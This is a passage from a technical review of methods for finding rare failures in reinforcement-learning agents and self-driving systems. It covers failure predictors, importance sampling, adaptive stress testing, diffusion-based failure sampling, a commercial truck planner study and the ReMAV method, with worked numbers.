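*q*(*x*) ∝ √*f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the ordinary density and *f*(*x*) is the true failure probability at *x*. Each failure carries the usual weight, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the variance grows with the sum of *f*(*x*)*p*(*x*)²/*q*(*x*) over all conditions. The square root makes that sum as small as possible.

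Suppose half of all tracks are hard and half are easy, and the agent crashes in 1 of 100 runs on a hard track and 1 of 10,000 on an easy one. The risks differ by a factor of 100 and their square roots by a factor of 10, so the tester should run ten hard tracks for every easy one. This takes about 40% fewer episodes than random testing for the same precision. Running 100 hard tracks for every easy one would produce more crashes, but the occasional crash on an easy track would carry so much weight in the estimate that the tester would need as many episodes as with random testing.

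To draw tracks at the right frequency, the tester picks one at random, keeps it with probability √*f*(*x*), and otherwise discards it without simulating it. As with importance sampling in general, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as *f*(*x*) is never zero where the agent can fail.

In TORCS, estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. This reduction of about 15-fold is far smaller than the 198-fold reduction in the search, although the agent and the predictor are of the same kind. The difference arises because an estimate has to account for all the failures, while a search can stop at the easiest one. Uesato and colleagues could check the estimates because they had also run five million random episodes. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the median search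 from 110,000 episodes to 33 and the estimate from 510,000 to 15,000.

### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures. The TORCS results provide some support for this. Developers had trained the agents on sharper bends than the test tracks contained, and fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have appeared in the test. The finished agents failed on none of those tracks, so replaying old failures found nothing. The predictor trained on the same log still found new failures within a few episodes.

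Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on an agent that brakes for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. When only the car's initial speed varied, finding a failure took 6 episodes on average, compared with 10,738 by random sampling. When they added a patch of road with varying friction, the averages were 36 and 22,252. But they found that the predictor's performance varied widely with the course of training. Agents do not improve steadily, so an earlier version is not always weaker, and its failures can be a poor guide to later ones. Uesato and colleagues saw the same irregular progress in 50 snapshots of a humanoid agent.

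To fix this, they fitted a probability distribution to the known failures, drew half of the tests from it, and updated it whenever the predictor found a new failure. Combining the distribution with the predictor reduced the averages to 3 and 5 episodes. The distribution alone was less dependable, needing 4 episodes in the harder task but 3,991 in the easier one.

A more direct check is to run the logged starting conditions again with the finished agent. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, did so for three agents: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright, and one that steers a simulated car called DonkeyCar from camera images. Their counts imply these approximate shares:

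| Agent | Logged failures that now pass | Current failures logged as passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 60% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 59% | 57% |
| DonkeyCar | 38% | 44% |

Some of these changes are luck, because the same starting condition can lead to different outcomes and each one ran only once. Even so, a single logged failure is weak evidence about the finished agent, though the overall pattern is more informative. Xu and colleagues measured how well predictors ranked the finished agent's failures above its passes, on a scale where a random order scores the failure rate and a perfect one scores 1. A simple neural network trained on the log scored 0.235 on DonkeyCar, against about 0.128 for a random order, and 0.061 on parking, against 0.014. Weak and strong agents therefore seem to struggle in similar kinds of situations, though often not in the same ones.

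If the weaker agents' failures don't resemble those of the tested agent, a search only wastes episodes, but a risk estimate will usually be too low, as in the earlier example of a tester who guesses wrong about heavy rain. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which helps reduce this problem. They also propose running random testing in parallel. If random testing finds at least several failures, the tester uses the estimate from random testing, and otherwise the one from the predictor.

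This safeguard guarantees that the whole procedure needs at most twice as many episodes as random testing, but it does not limit the error. If the agent fails once in a million episodes in a way the predictor missed, 10,000 random episodes will almost certainly not reveal that failure either.

### Searching with the predictor

The 2018 procedure can only choose among the conditions it happens to draw. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use the predictor to construct dangerous conditions step by step. They call it a *surrogate model*, a learned model that stands in for the simulator and takes less compute to run. Their tool, Indago, starts from a condition in which the agent failed during training. It calculates which parameter affects the predicted risk most, changes that parameter in the direction that raises the risk, and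 repeats. It can do this to one condition at a time (hill climbing) or to a population of conditions that it also recombines (a genetic algorithm). A later section covers surrogates as a baseline for testing complete driving stacks.

These are the average numbers of failures in 100 tests:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw many and run the riskiest, as in 2018 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
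| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

In this comparison, the 2018 procedure was about 5 times as efficient as random testing on the driving task, far below 198 times. As in the ICST contest, frequent failures limited the possible gain, in this case to about 100-fold. The predictor was also weak. The log contained only 194 usable failures, and on held-out data only 25% of the failures the predictor flagged were real, while it found 12% of the real ones. DonkeyCar tracks also have to satisfy complicated rules, so sampling many of them is slow.

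The genetic algorithm found more failures than hill climbing, 42 against 11, but the car's behaviour varied less across them. The genetic algorithm's failures scored 0.13 for this variety on the evenness scale from 0 to 1, while those from hill climbing scored 0.87. Some of the 42 may also be copies of logged cases, because Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude such copies from their count. When Xu and colleagues ran a genetic search from logged DonkeyCar failures with their own predictor, about 37 of 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of logged cases.

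To test the search when the old failure conditions no longer make agents fail, they trained new agents on easier tasks until replaying the log produced only one or two failures. They then started the hill climbing from random conditions. With a pass-or-fail predictor, the search found 3 failures on each task. With a predictor of a continuous score, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, it found 3 in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. The driving log contained only 13 failures, so a predictor that could also learn from near-failures had much more to learn from.

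Later work changed both the goal of the search and the predictor. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago to reward tests that differ from those already selected. They report finding up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago for the self-driving car and up to 40% more for parking.

Xu and colleagues replaced the predictor with a *world model*, a network that learns how an episode unfolds. Given a new track, it repeatedly predicts the agent's next action, the resulting state and the chance that the episode ends there, until the predicted episode is over. It does this several times and averages the predicted failures. They compared it with five simpler kinds of predictor that score the starting condition directly. Of these, a neural network ranked failures best on parking and a polynomial model did best on the other two tasks. The world model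 had the highest average on all three tasks, though its lead over the polynomial model on the humanoid task could be due to chance.

In 50 DonkeyCar tests, a group of ten world models found 12.2 new failures on average, the best group of simpler predictors found 6.8, and random testing found fewer than one. Training the ten world models takes about ten hours of computing. Ten simple neural networks found 6.4 new failures and take less than two hours to train, so they need less computing time per new failure in a single campaign of 50 tests. World models make more sense if the tester will run many campaigns on the same agent, or if each test takes a lot of time or money.

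### When the reward stops helping

Other tools for testing these agents guide their search by the *reward*, the score that the agent learned to maximise. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) argues that the reward becomes less useful as a guide once an agent is well trained, because the agent earns high rewards in almost every situation. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, every passing episode earns exactly 500 points, so a search can't use the reward to tell passing episodes apart.

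Their alternative, Prior Random Testing, relies on the tester's understanding of the task to identify which starting conditions look hardest, such as a tilted pole on a fast-moving cart. The algorithm then spreads its tests evenly, with priority for the hard region. If one parameter runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8, the next test goes at or near 0, because 0 is 0.3 away from the nearest test and the middle of the gap, 0.55, is only 0.25 away. This rule favours extreme values, which are often the hardest, and the tester can shift the priority if the hard region lies elsewhere. With several parameters, the algorithm first fills the widest gap in any of them, then chooses the next parameter using only earlier tests with similar values. It needs no training log or results from earlier episodes.

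Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random episodes. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 campaigns. The last column is for the best of three tools guided mainly by reward.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best reward-guided tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 |
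| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, low rewards surrounded the failures and led a tool called MDPFuzz directly to them. MDPFuzz's count of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 random episodes it received as preparation. Prior Random Testing did less well in Mountain Car because the failures were some distance from the region the tester had marked as hardest.

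The humanoid result is weaker than it looks in the table. That agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random episodes, or once every 893 tests on average, so the 20 random campaigns probably took longer than average by chance. Compared with 893 tests, the reduction is 41% instead of 58%.

Lin and colleagues did not test a driving agent or compare their method with a failure predictor such as Indago's. Their criticism of rewards does not apply to a predictor that learns from logged passes and failures. Their maps of failures lend some support to the 2018 assumption. In each of three tasks, agents trained with three different algorithms had clusters of failures in the same hard regions. If agents with different training fail in similar places, successive versions of one agent may well do so too. But the maps also show isolated failures outside those regions, which Prior Random Testing found only slowly,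 by spreading its tests evenly.

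## Adaptive stress testing, from a simulated crosswalk to a commercial truck planner

*Adaptive stress testing* intervenes throughout an episode, whereas a failure predictor only chooses how the episode starts. The tester is a reinforcement-learning agent that searches for the most likely failure by choosing a disturbance at every time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a measured position.

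In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They consider probability because a tester can nearly always produce a crash by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and engineers learn little from such a crash unless it is reasonably likely.

### How the reward steers the search

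In each training episode, the agent chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the driving system reacts. The simulator then returns the probability of that disturbance and a signal for whether the system has failed. The agent collects a reward and chooses the next disturbance, until the system fails or time runs out. Over many episodes it adjusts its choices to earn a higher total. In the version that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend, the reward at each step is essentially

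- log *p*(*x*ₜ) while the episode continues
- 0 when the system fails
- −α − β*d* when time runs out without a failure

Here α is a large penalty, and *d* is an optional measure of how far the episode was from a failure, such as the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The rewards of a failing episode add up to log *p*(*x*), the likelihood measure described earlier. Since log *p*(*x*) increases with *p*(*x*), the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

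Suppose the agent has tried three sequences. The first contains almost no disturbance, has a log-probability of −2 and ends without a crash. The second causes a crash through a huge sensor error and has a log-probability of −20. The third causes a crash through several small errors and has a log-probability of −9. With α = 10,000 and no distance term, the totals are −10,002, −20 and −9. The agent learns to favor the third sequence, which is e¹¹, or about 60,000, times as likely as the second.

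If the penalty were too small, the agent would learn to produce uneventful sequences. With α = 5, for example, the uneventful sequence would earn −7, a higher reward than either crash. The distance term is the kind of guiding score that Koren and Kochenderfer switched off in the crosswalk experiments described earlier.

Even if the agent finds the most likely failure, the total risk may be much higher than the probability of that one failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the agent can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

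The agent doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same episode, so the tester can replay any failure exactly. Lee and colleagues also built a variant that runs two systems side by side and rewards the agent for finding failures that occur in only one of them. A developer can use it to look for problems that a new software version has introduced.

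### The crosswalk, and 25 copies of one failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. A modified Intelligent Driver Model drove a simulated car toward a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, braking for pedestrians in the road but not for those still on the kerb. At every time step, the search agent chose two accelerations and four measurement errors for each pedestrian. The study compared a tree search with deep reinforcement learning by counting the simulator steps each one used.

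| Scenario | Tree search, as reported | Tree search, average of one run | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16 million | 1 million |

The study concludes that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs. But each reported tree-search figure is the average over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the 4-metre scenario, reinforcement learning took about 43 times as many steps as a single tree-search run. In the other two, a single tree-search run took 6 to 16 times as many steps as reinforcement learning. The tree-search count also stops at the first collision, while the reinforcement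 learning count does not. Reinforcement learning found collisions with higher rewards than tree search did in all three scenarios.

A more probable failure did not always earn a higher reward, because the study replaced log *p* with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value, roughly in standard deviations. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a crash with one jolt of 4 standard deviations or with four jolts of 1. Under the normal distribution the study assumed, the four small jolts are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. But the penalty is 1.6 for the large jolt and 2.8 in total for the four small ones, so the less likely crash earns the higher reward.

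Koren, Alsaif and colleagues acknowledge that the pedestrian was to blame in two of the three scenarios, and that those collisions don't show a designer what to improve. Their oracle counted every collision as a failure, so nothing directed the agent toward the car's mistakes in particular.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) saw the same problem in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The repetition is unsurprising because, under this reward, the highest-scoring failures are likely to be similar to the single best one.

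They then added a bonus for failures whose paths were far from those of earlier failures. To compare two paths, the algorithm cuts each into the same number of segments, finds the average position in each segment, and measures how far apart the paths are on average. With the same number of search iterations, the 25 failures now included 4 in which the car came too close to a pedestrian through its own fault and 6 in which one car came too close to the other. The remaining 15 were still the pedestrian's fault. In a separate experiment, they counted a collision only if the car had broken the formal driving rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for long enough beforehand. Most of these collisions involved improper driving in more than a quarter of the time steps.

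Once the reward includes points for unusual failures, the most likely failure no longer gets the highest reward. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) dropped probability from the reward altogether, because nobody had a good probability model for the lane changes and braking of eight interacting cars. They instead used a classifier trained on people's judgements of which moments looked dangerous. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe time steps was 32%, compared with 21% for a reward based on the distance to the car ahead.

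### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Early versions also needed a lot of simulation. The first solver for cars had to learn from scratch for every starting condition. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) changed the solver so that similar conditions could share what the agent had learned. Even so, thousands of training episodes are hard to run in a simulator that models sensors and vehicle dynamics in detail.

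Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for a failure in a fast, low-fidelity simulator and used the *backward algorithm* to try to reproduce it in a high-fidelity one. The agent starts in the high-fidelity simulator ten steps before the end of the original failure, so that it has little left to do, and learns to cause a crash from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves four steps back, until the agent can produce the whole episode. The agent may depart from the original failure, which helps when the same disturbances do not quite cause a crash in the high-fidelity simulator. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a crash, the algorithm rejects the failure as a product of the low-fidelity simulator.

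The experiments again used a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table gives the number of simulation steps to a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed simulator only | Backward algorithm | Backward algorithm, reusing the trained agent | Extra steps in the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
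| No tracking filter | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No laser-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

When the agent started from scratch, the backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many detailed steps as the baseline, but it also used the low-fidelity steps listed in the last column. Without the tracking filter, it saved 26,200 detailed steps and used 112,000 low-fidelity ones, so it reduces total computation only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about a quarter of the computation of a detailed one. In the perception case, it would reduce the total even if both kinds of step took the same computation. The figures include no spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Reusing the trained agent was faster in every case the table shows, but in other trials it found no failure.

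As a demonstration, the team ran the method on DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed simulator. The method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a typical baseline would take more than four days. However, the driving system was still the simple Intelligent Driver Model.

Starting from failures found in the simpler simulator also biases the search. A failure that occurs only in the detailed simulator gives the search no simpler version to start from, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer advise against using the method to estimate a failure probability. The ReMAV paper, described in the next section, compares its method with the backward algorithm.

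### Learning the range of failures

A bonus for dissimilarity pushes a search away from failures it has already found. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that aims to reproduce the whole distribution of failures, with each kind appearing about as often as it would among real failures. The method uses a *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random numbers to examples until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to reverse the process step by step. It can then turn fresh random numbers into new examples, which here are sequences of disturbances.

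If failures are rare, there are too few examples to train on, so the method approaches them in rounds:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from their ordinary distribution and run each one in the simulator.
2. Score how close each episode came to failure, and find the score that separates the least safe 30% from the rest.
3. Train the model on the sequences beyond that threshold, together with their scores.
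4. Ask the model for new sequences with scores between the threshold and outright failure, run them, and return to step 2.

The share kept is adjustable, and Delecki and colleagues kept half in most of their experiments. By a rough calculation, if the model did no more than reproduce the kept sequences perfectly, each round at 30% would make failures about 3.3 times as frequent. Two rounds would make them about 11 times as frequent, and reaching a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about eight rounds. The scores help the model generate sequences beyond those it has already seen. In a small test problem, they cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

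Delecki and colleagues could check the variety of the failures directly, because they had collected 1,000 true failures per problem through random testing. Their *coverage* is the share of true failures that have a generated failure close by. Unlike coverage in the tool competitions, it falls when every method misses the same kind of failure. On a simulated lunar lander, 91% of the episodes from adaptive stress testing ended in failure, but its coverage was only 3%. The diffusion model had a failure rate of 67% and a coverage of 88%. On the collision-avoidance system of an F-16 aircraft, coverage was 0.2% for adaptive stress testing and 98% for the diffusion model. This check takes a lot of computation. Random testing of the lander took two billion episodes, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

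*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares two search methods at a four-way intersection. In three of four scenarios, samples from a diffusion model caused failures more often than samples from the cross-entropy method, which fits a simpler probability distribution to the most dangerous samples.

### A truck planner that random testing could not break

These driving experiments all used simple driver models or agents trained for research. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both methods to the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Six of the nine researchers work at Stanford and three at Torc, which also supported the study. The planner chooses among possible paths using a hierarchy of rules, refines the chosen path for safety and comfort,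 and has separate safety overrides.

In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a motorway. The disturbance is an error in that vehicle's measured position, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres plus a small share of the sideways distance. A collision counts as failure. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of random episodes, and Torc's planner crashed in none.

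Both search methods had 1,000 training episodes. Stress testing used the reward described above, with the closest approach during the whole episode as the distance term. The diffusion model started from 500 random sequences, kept the least safe 30%, and trained again after 500 new ones. These are the results of the test episodes that followed:

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
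|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Computing time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Episodes ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability | not given | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The trained stress-testing agent also caused a collision in all 200 episodes in which the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter, so it had not just memorised one situation.

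Random testing never reached a first failure, so these results give no acceleration factor, only a lower limit on the ratio of failure rates. After 2,000 episodes without a failure, the failure probability under this noise is below 0.15% by the rule of three. Trained stress testing therefore finds failures at least 630 times as often as random testing.

The guaranteed gain is much smaller if training episodes are counted. Stress testing crashed the truck in 87.7% of its 1,000 training episodes, so at most 123 ended without a collision, and the first collision came by episode 124. Random testing would need at least 667 episodes on average, about five times as many. The true advantage could be far larger, whether or not training is counted, but measuring it would require running enough random episodes to see the planner fail.

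The agent caused crashes at a high rate almost from the start of training, so it did not have to search hard for them. Large position errors probably make the planner fail easily, and the difficult part is finding errors that cause crashes but are small enough to be plausible.

The diffusion model's 3.1% is low compared with the 67% and 69% on the lander and the F-16, but Delecki and colleagues allowed 50,000 to 100,000 simulated episodes per problem. Warner and colleagues had 1,000 because their simulation environment limited the total running time. Two rounds of training may have been too few.

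### What a collision costs

The costs per collision cover only the test episodes, at $1.20 an hour for one rented graphics processor. Including the cost of training changes them considerably, as does including the collisions that occurred during training.

| Costs included | Collisions included | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | Test | $0.023 | $0.52 |
| Test and training | Test | $0.06 | $2.25 |
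| Test and training | Test and training | $0.015 | $0.61 |
| Test, training and tuning | Test | about $0.23 | not reported |

The last row is an estimate. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried 15 different settings for stress testing with 300 episodes each, or 4,500 episodes in total. That is more than three times the number in the main training and test runs combined. At the speed of the main training run, these episodes would have taken about 40 hours and cost $48. With tuning included, finding a collision costs ten times the reported figure, although a tester who reuses the settings on the next software version would not pay for tuning again.

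Stress testing remains cheaper under each of these counts, but the sums are so small that computing cost should have little bearing on which method to use. At the same rate, the entire experiment cost around $120, including the random episodes and the tuning. An engineer who spent five minutes on each of the 284 stress-testing collisions would need three working days, and much of that time would be wasted if most of the collisions repeat a few patterns.

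### Which failures were more likely?

Diffusion sampling found failures with higher log-probabilities than stress testing did. A value of −1,491 does not mean that a failure is practically impossible. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a log-probability of −693, yet one such sequence occurs whenever someone tosses a coin 1,000 times. Log-probabilities are meaningful only as differences between sequences of equal length. Taken at face value, the gap of about 1,380 between the two methods means that an average diffusion failure was 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as an average stress-testing failure.

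A collision ends an episode and stops the sum, so the episodes differed in length. Warner and colleagues acknowledge this for random episodes, which run to the end, but still describe the diffusion failures as about as likely as random sequences. Suppose ordinary noise contributes −2 per time step and a full episode has 750 steps. A random episode then scores −1,500. An episode with the same score that ends in a collision after 500 steps averages −3 per step, so its noise was much less ordinary than the equal totals suggest. Dividing by the number of steps, or cutting the random episodes off at the same moment, would give a fairer comparison. Differences in collision time may also explain part of the gap between the two search methods.

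Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, so it is still odd that it found the less likely ones. Part of the reason is incomplete training. Its average log-probability was −4,506 during training and −2,870 afterwards, and 1,000 episodes may not have been enough to reach the best sequence.

The results of stress testing also depend on its settings. Cutting the penalty α from 10,000 to 500 lowered the failure rate from 96% to 45% and raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,465, though results at intermediate penalties showed no steady trend. With two other learning rates, the failure rate was only 3% and the average log-probabilities were −1,186 and −1,885, similar to the results of diffusion sampling. The difference between the 94.6% and 3.1% failure rates may therefore reflect the chosen settings as well as the methods.

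Warner and colleagues also describe the diffusion failures as more diverse, but they do not count the failure modes among them, and nine collisions would be little data for such a count. Delecki and colleagues provide better evidence for diversity because they measured coverage, though on other systems.

### Could the truck have avoided the collision?

Warner and colleagues separated planner failures from unavoidable collisions by calculating the deceleration the truck would have needed to prevent each collision. When one vehicle is behind another, this is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. They classed a collision as physically unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck's brakes can deliver. Four of the nine diffusion collisions were unavoidable by this measure, and the other five counted as planner failures. Another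 ten episodes were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

Counting only the five planner failures raises the cost of diffusion sampling from $0.52 to $0.93 per failure. Warner and colleagues don't report how many of the stress testing collisions were avoidable. Those collisions were more violent on average, so the unavoidable share could be quite different. Stress testing would still cost less per planner failure even if only 8 of its 284 collisions were avoidable.

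The classification is open to question because the required deceleration changes during an episode. A truck closing on a car at 10 metres per second needs to decelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared when the gap is 20 metres, and at 10 metres per second squared when the gap is 5 metres. If the truck doesn't brake during the 1.5 seconds between those points, an easy stop becomes impossible. In the truck experiment, the required deceleration crossed the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact. By then the collisions were unavoidable, but a planner that had braked a second earlier might have prevented some of these four collisions.

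In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a rule that looks further back. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment they check in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough distance ahead to brake at 6.5 metres per second squared and stop with 1.5 metres to spare. Their method uses language models to write scenarios for a car simulator. Of the collisions it produced, 40% were avoidable with one speed policy and 80% with another. They describe the thresholds as their own rules of thumb, and the result as weak evidence that a collision exposes a correctable fault.

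The assumed braking strength also differs between studies. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that places sudden hazards in the path of driving models, allows braking at up to 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle needs 25 metres to stop at that rate, 28.6 metres at the truck's limit of 7, and 32.3 metres under the rule in *Teach-to-Crash*, including its margin. An obstacle that appears 28 metres ahead is avoidable under the benchmark's limit but unavoidable under the other two. It may be reasonable to assume a lower limit for a heavy truck than for a car, but the shares of avoidable collisions in different studies are comparable only if the limits match.

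If a position error makes a vehicle ahead appear to be in the next lane, the planner cannot brake for it in time. Whether the resulting collision counts as a planner failure depends on how large an error the planner should be able to tolerate.

### Sorting the failures

Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis* to find patterns in 300 failures from the trained stress-testing agent. Each failure is a long list of the position errors at every time step. The analysis finds the pattern of errors along which these lists differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each failure can then be summarised by a few numbers, one for the strength of each pattern.

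A clustering algorithm sorted these summaries into three groups. Warner and colleagues then ran the analysis in reverse to turn each group into a typical error sequence, which they call an *eigenfailure*. When they replayed these sequences in the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. An engineer could start with these three sequences instead of several hundred, and replay them after each software change. The largest errors in the sequences occurred just before the collision, which shows when the errors matter.

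The summary loses a lot of detail. Sideways errors followed a consistent pattern, but for lengthwise errors the first three components explained only 40% of the variation. The method also groups failures by the errors that preceded them, so failures caused by the same weakness in the planner could end up in different groups. Not every system has separate groups to find. Delecki and colleagues found them in only two of their five test problems, and not in their driving problem.

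The eigenfailures revealed a flaw in the tester. To cause a collision, the errors must shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. The tester first shifted it to the right, which made the sequence less likely without helping to cause the crash.

### Noise as an upper bound

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper bound, a specification of the largest errors that the truck's perception system is allowed to make. They did not measure the errors of a real sensor, which are skewed, expensive to characterise and specific to the hardware. They argue that if a real sensor stays within the specification, the truck should be at least as safe on the road as it was under the simulated noise.

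A good result in simulation carries over to any better sensor, provided that smaller errors never make the planner drive worse. The 2,000 random episodes without a failure therefore suggest a failure probability below 0.15% for this cut-in scenario with any sensor that meets the specification, leaving aside differences between the simulator and the road. The collisions found by the two search methods may not carry over, because a sensor much better than required may never produce the errors behind them. These collisions show what could happen within the specification, and an engineer would have to compare the errors behind them with recordings from the real sensor to see whether it produces such errors.

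The specification also limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise model draws a new error independently at every time step, so 20 errors in a row to the left have a probability of about 1 in a million. A long shift to one side therefore has a very low log-probability and looks like an unrealistic failure. But a leftward shift made the truck crash, and such shifts would be routine with a slightly misaligned camera, which could place every vehicle 0.2 metres too far to the left all day and still meet the specification.

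## A reward model that chooses when to disturb the car (ReMAV)

*ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) leaves the car alone most of the time, whereas adaptive stress testing can disturb it at every time step. The method learns from recordings how the car normally drives, then adds a little noise only when the driving looks abnormal. Sharif and Marijan interpret abnormal driving as a sign that the driving agent is uncertain. The paper appeared in an IEEE journal in 2024.

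### Learning a reward from recorded driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Researchers mostly use it to copy skilled behaviour when a good reward is hard to write down. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), for example, uses it to model human drivers. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to trained agents to make their behaviour easier to understand. Sharif and Marijan know of no earlier use in testing self-driving cars.

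In the first of the method's three steps, the tester lets the car drive normally and records its state *s* and its action *a* at every time step. Sharif and Marijan did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car they had trained by reinforcement learning. The state was a camera image of 168 by 168 pixels, and the car chose among nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. Recording 150 episodes of 2,000 steps took four hours.

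In the second step, the tester learns a reward from these recordings. Sharif and Marijan adapted an algorithm from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is an imitator that tries to drive like the tested car. The other, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and an action and estimates *D*(*s*, *a*), the probability that the pair came from the recordings and not from the imitator. Training the discriminator means reducing

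*L* = −average of log *D*(*s*, *a*) over the car's pairs − average of log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)) over the imitator's pairs

which is small when *D* is close to 1 for the car and close to 0 for the imitator. The reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = log *D*(*s*, *a*) − log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))

If the discriminator rates both sources of a pair as equally likely, *D* is 0.5 and the reward is 0. A pair with *D* = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.2, and one with *D* = 0.1 gets −2.2. The imitator learns to increase its reward, which makes its driving harder to distinguish from the car's. The discriminator then trains on the new examples, and the cycle repeats. After 500 episodes, Sharif and Marijan stopped using the imitator and kept the reward as a score for the tested car.

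The third step is the test itself. They scored 60 more episodes of undisturbed driving and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards in each scenario. The threshold for adding noise was

β = μ − 2σ

Whenever the car's reward fell below β, ReMAV disturbed the next time step in one of two ways. Image noise added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the camera image. Traffic noise added a random number between 0 and 0.001 to the action of a pedestrian or another car.

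In the journal version, Sharif and Marijan (2024) describe the method as identifying weaknesses "without the need for active interaction". That is true of the tested car, which doesn't have to drive while the reward model trains, but the imitator has to drive in the simulator to produce its examples. It drove for 500 episodes, or a million time steps, about as many as the tested car needed to learn to drive. Including recording and scoring, the preparation took 1.42 million steps.

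### Three scenarios and two kinds of untargeted noise

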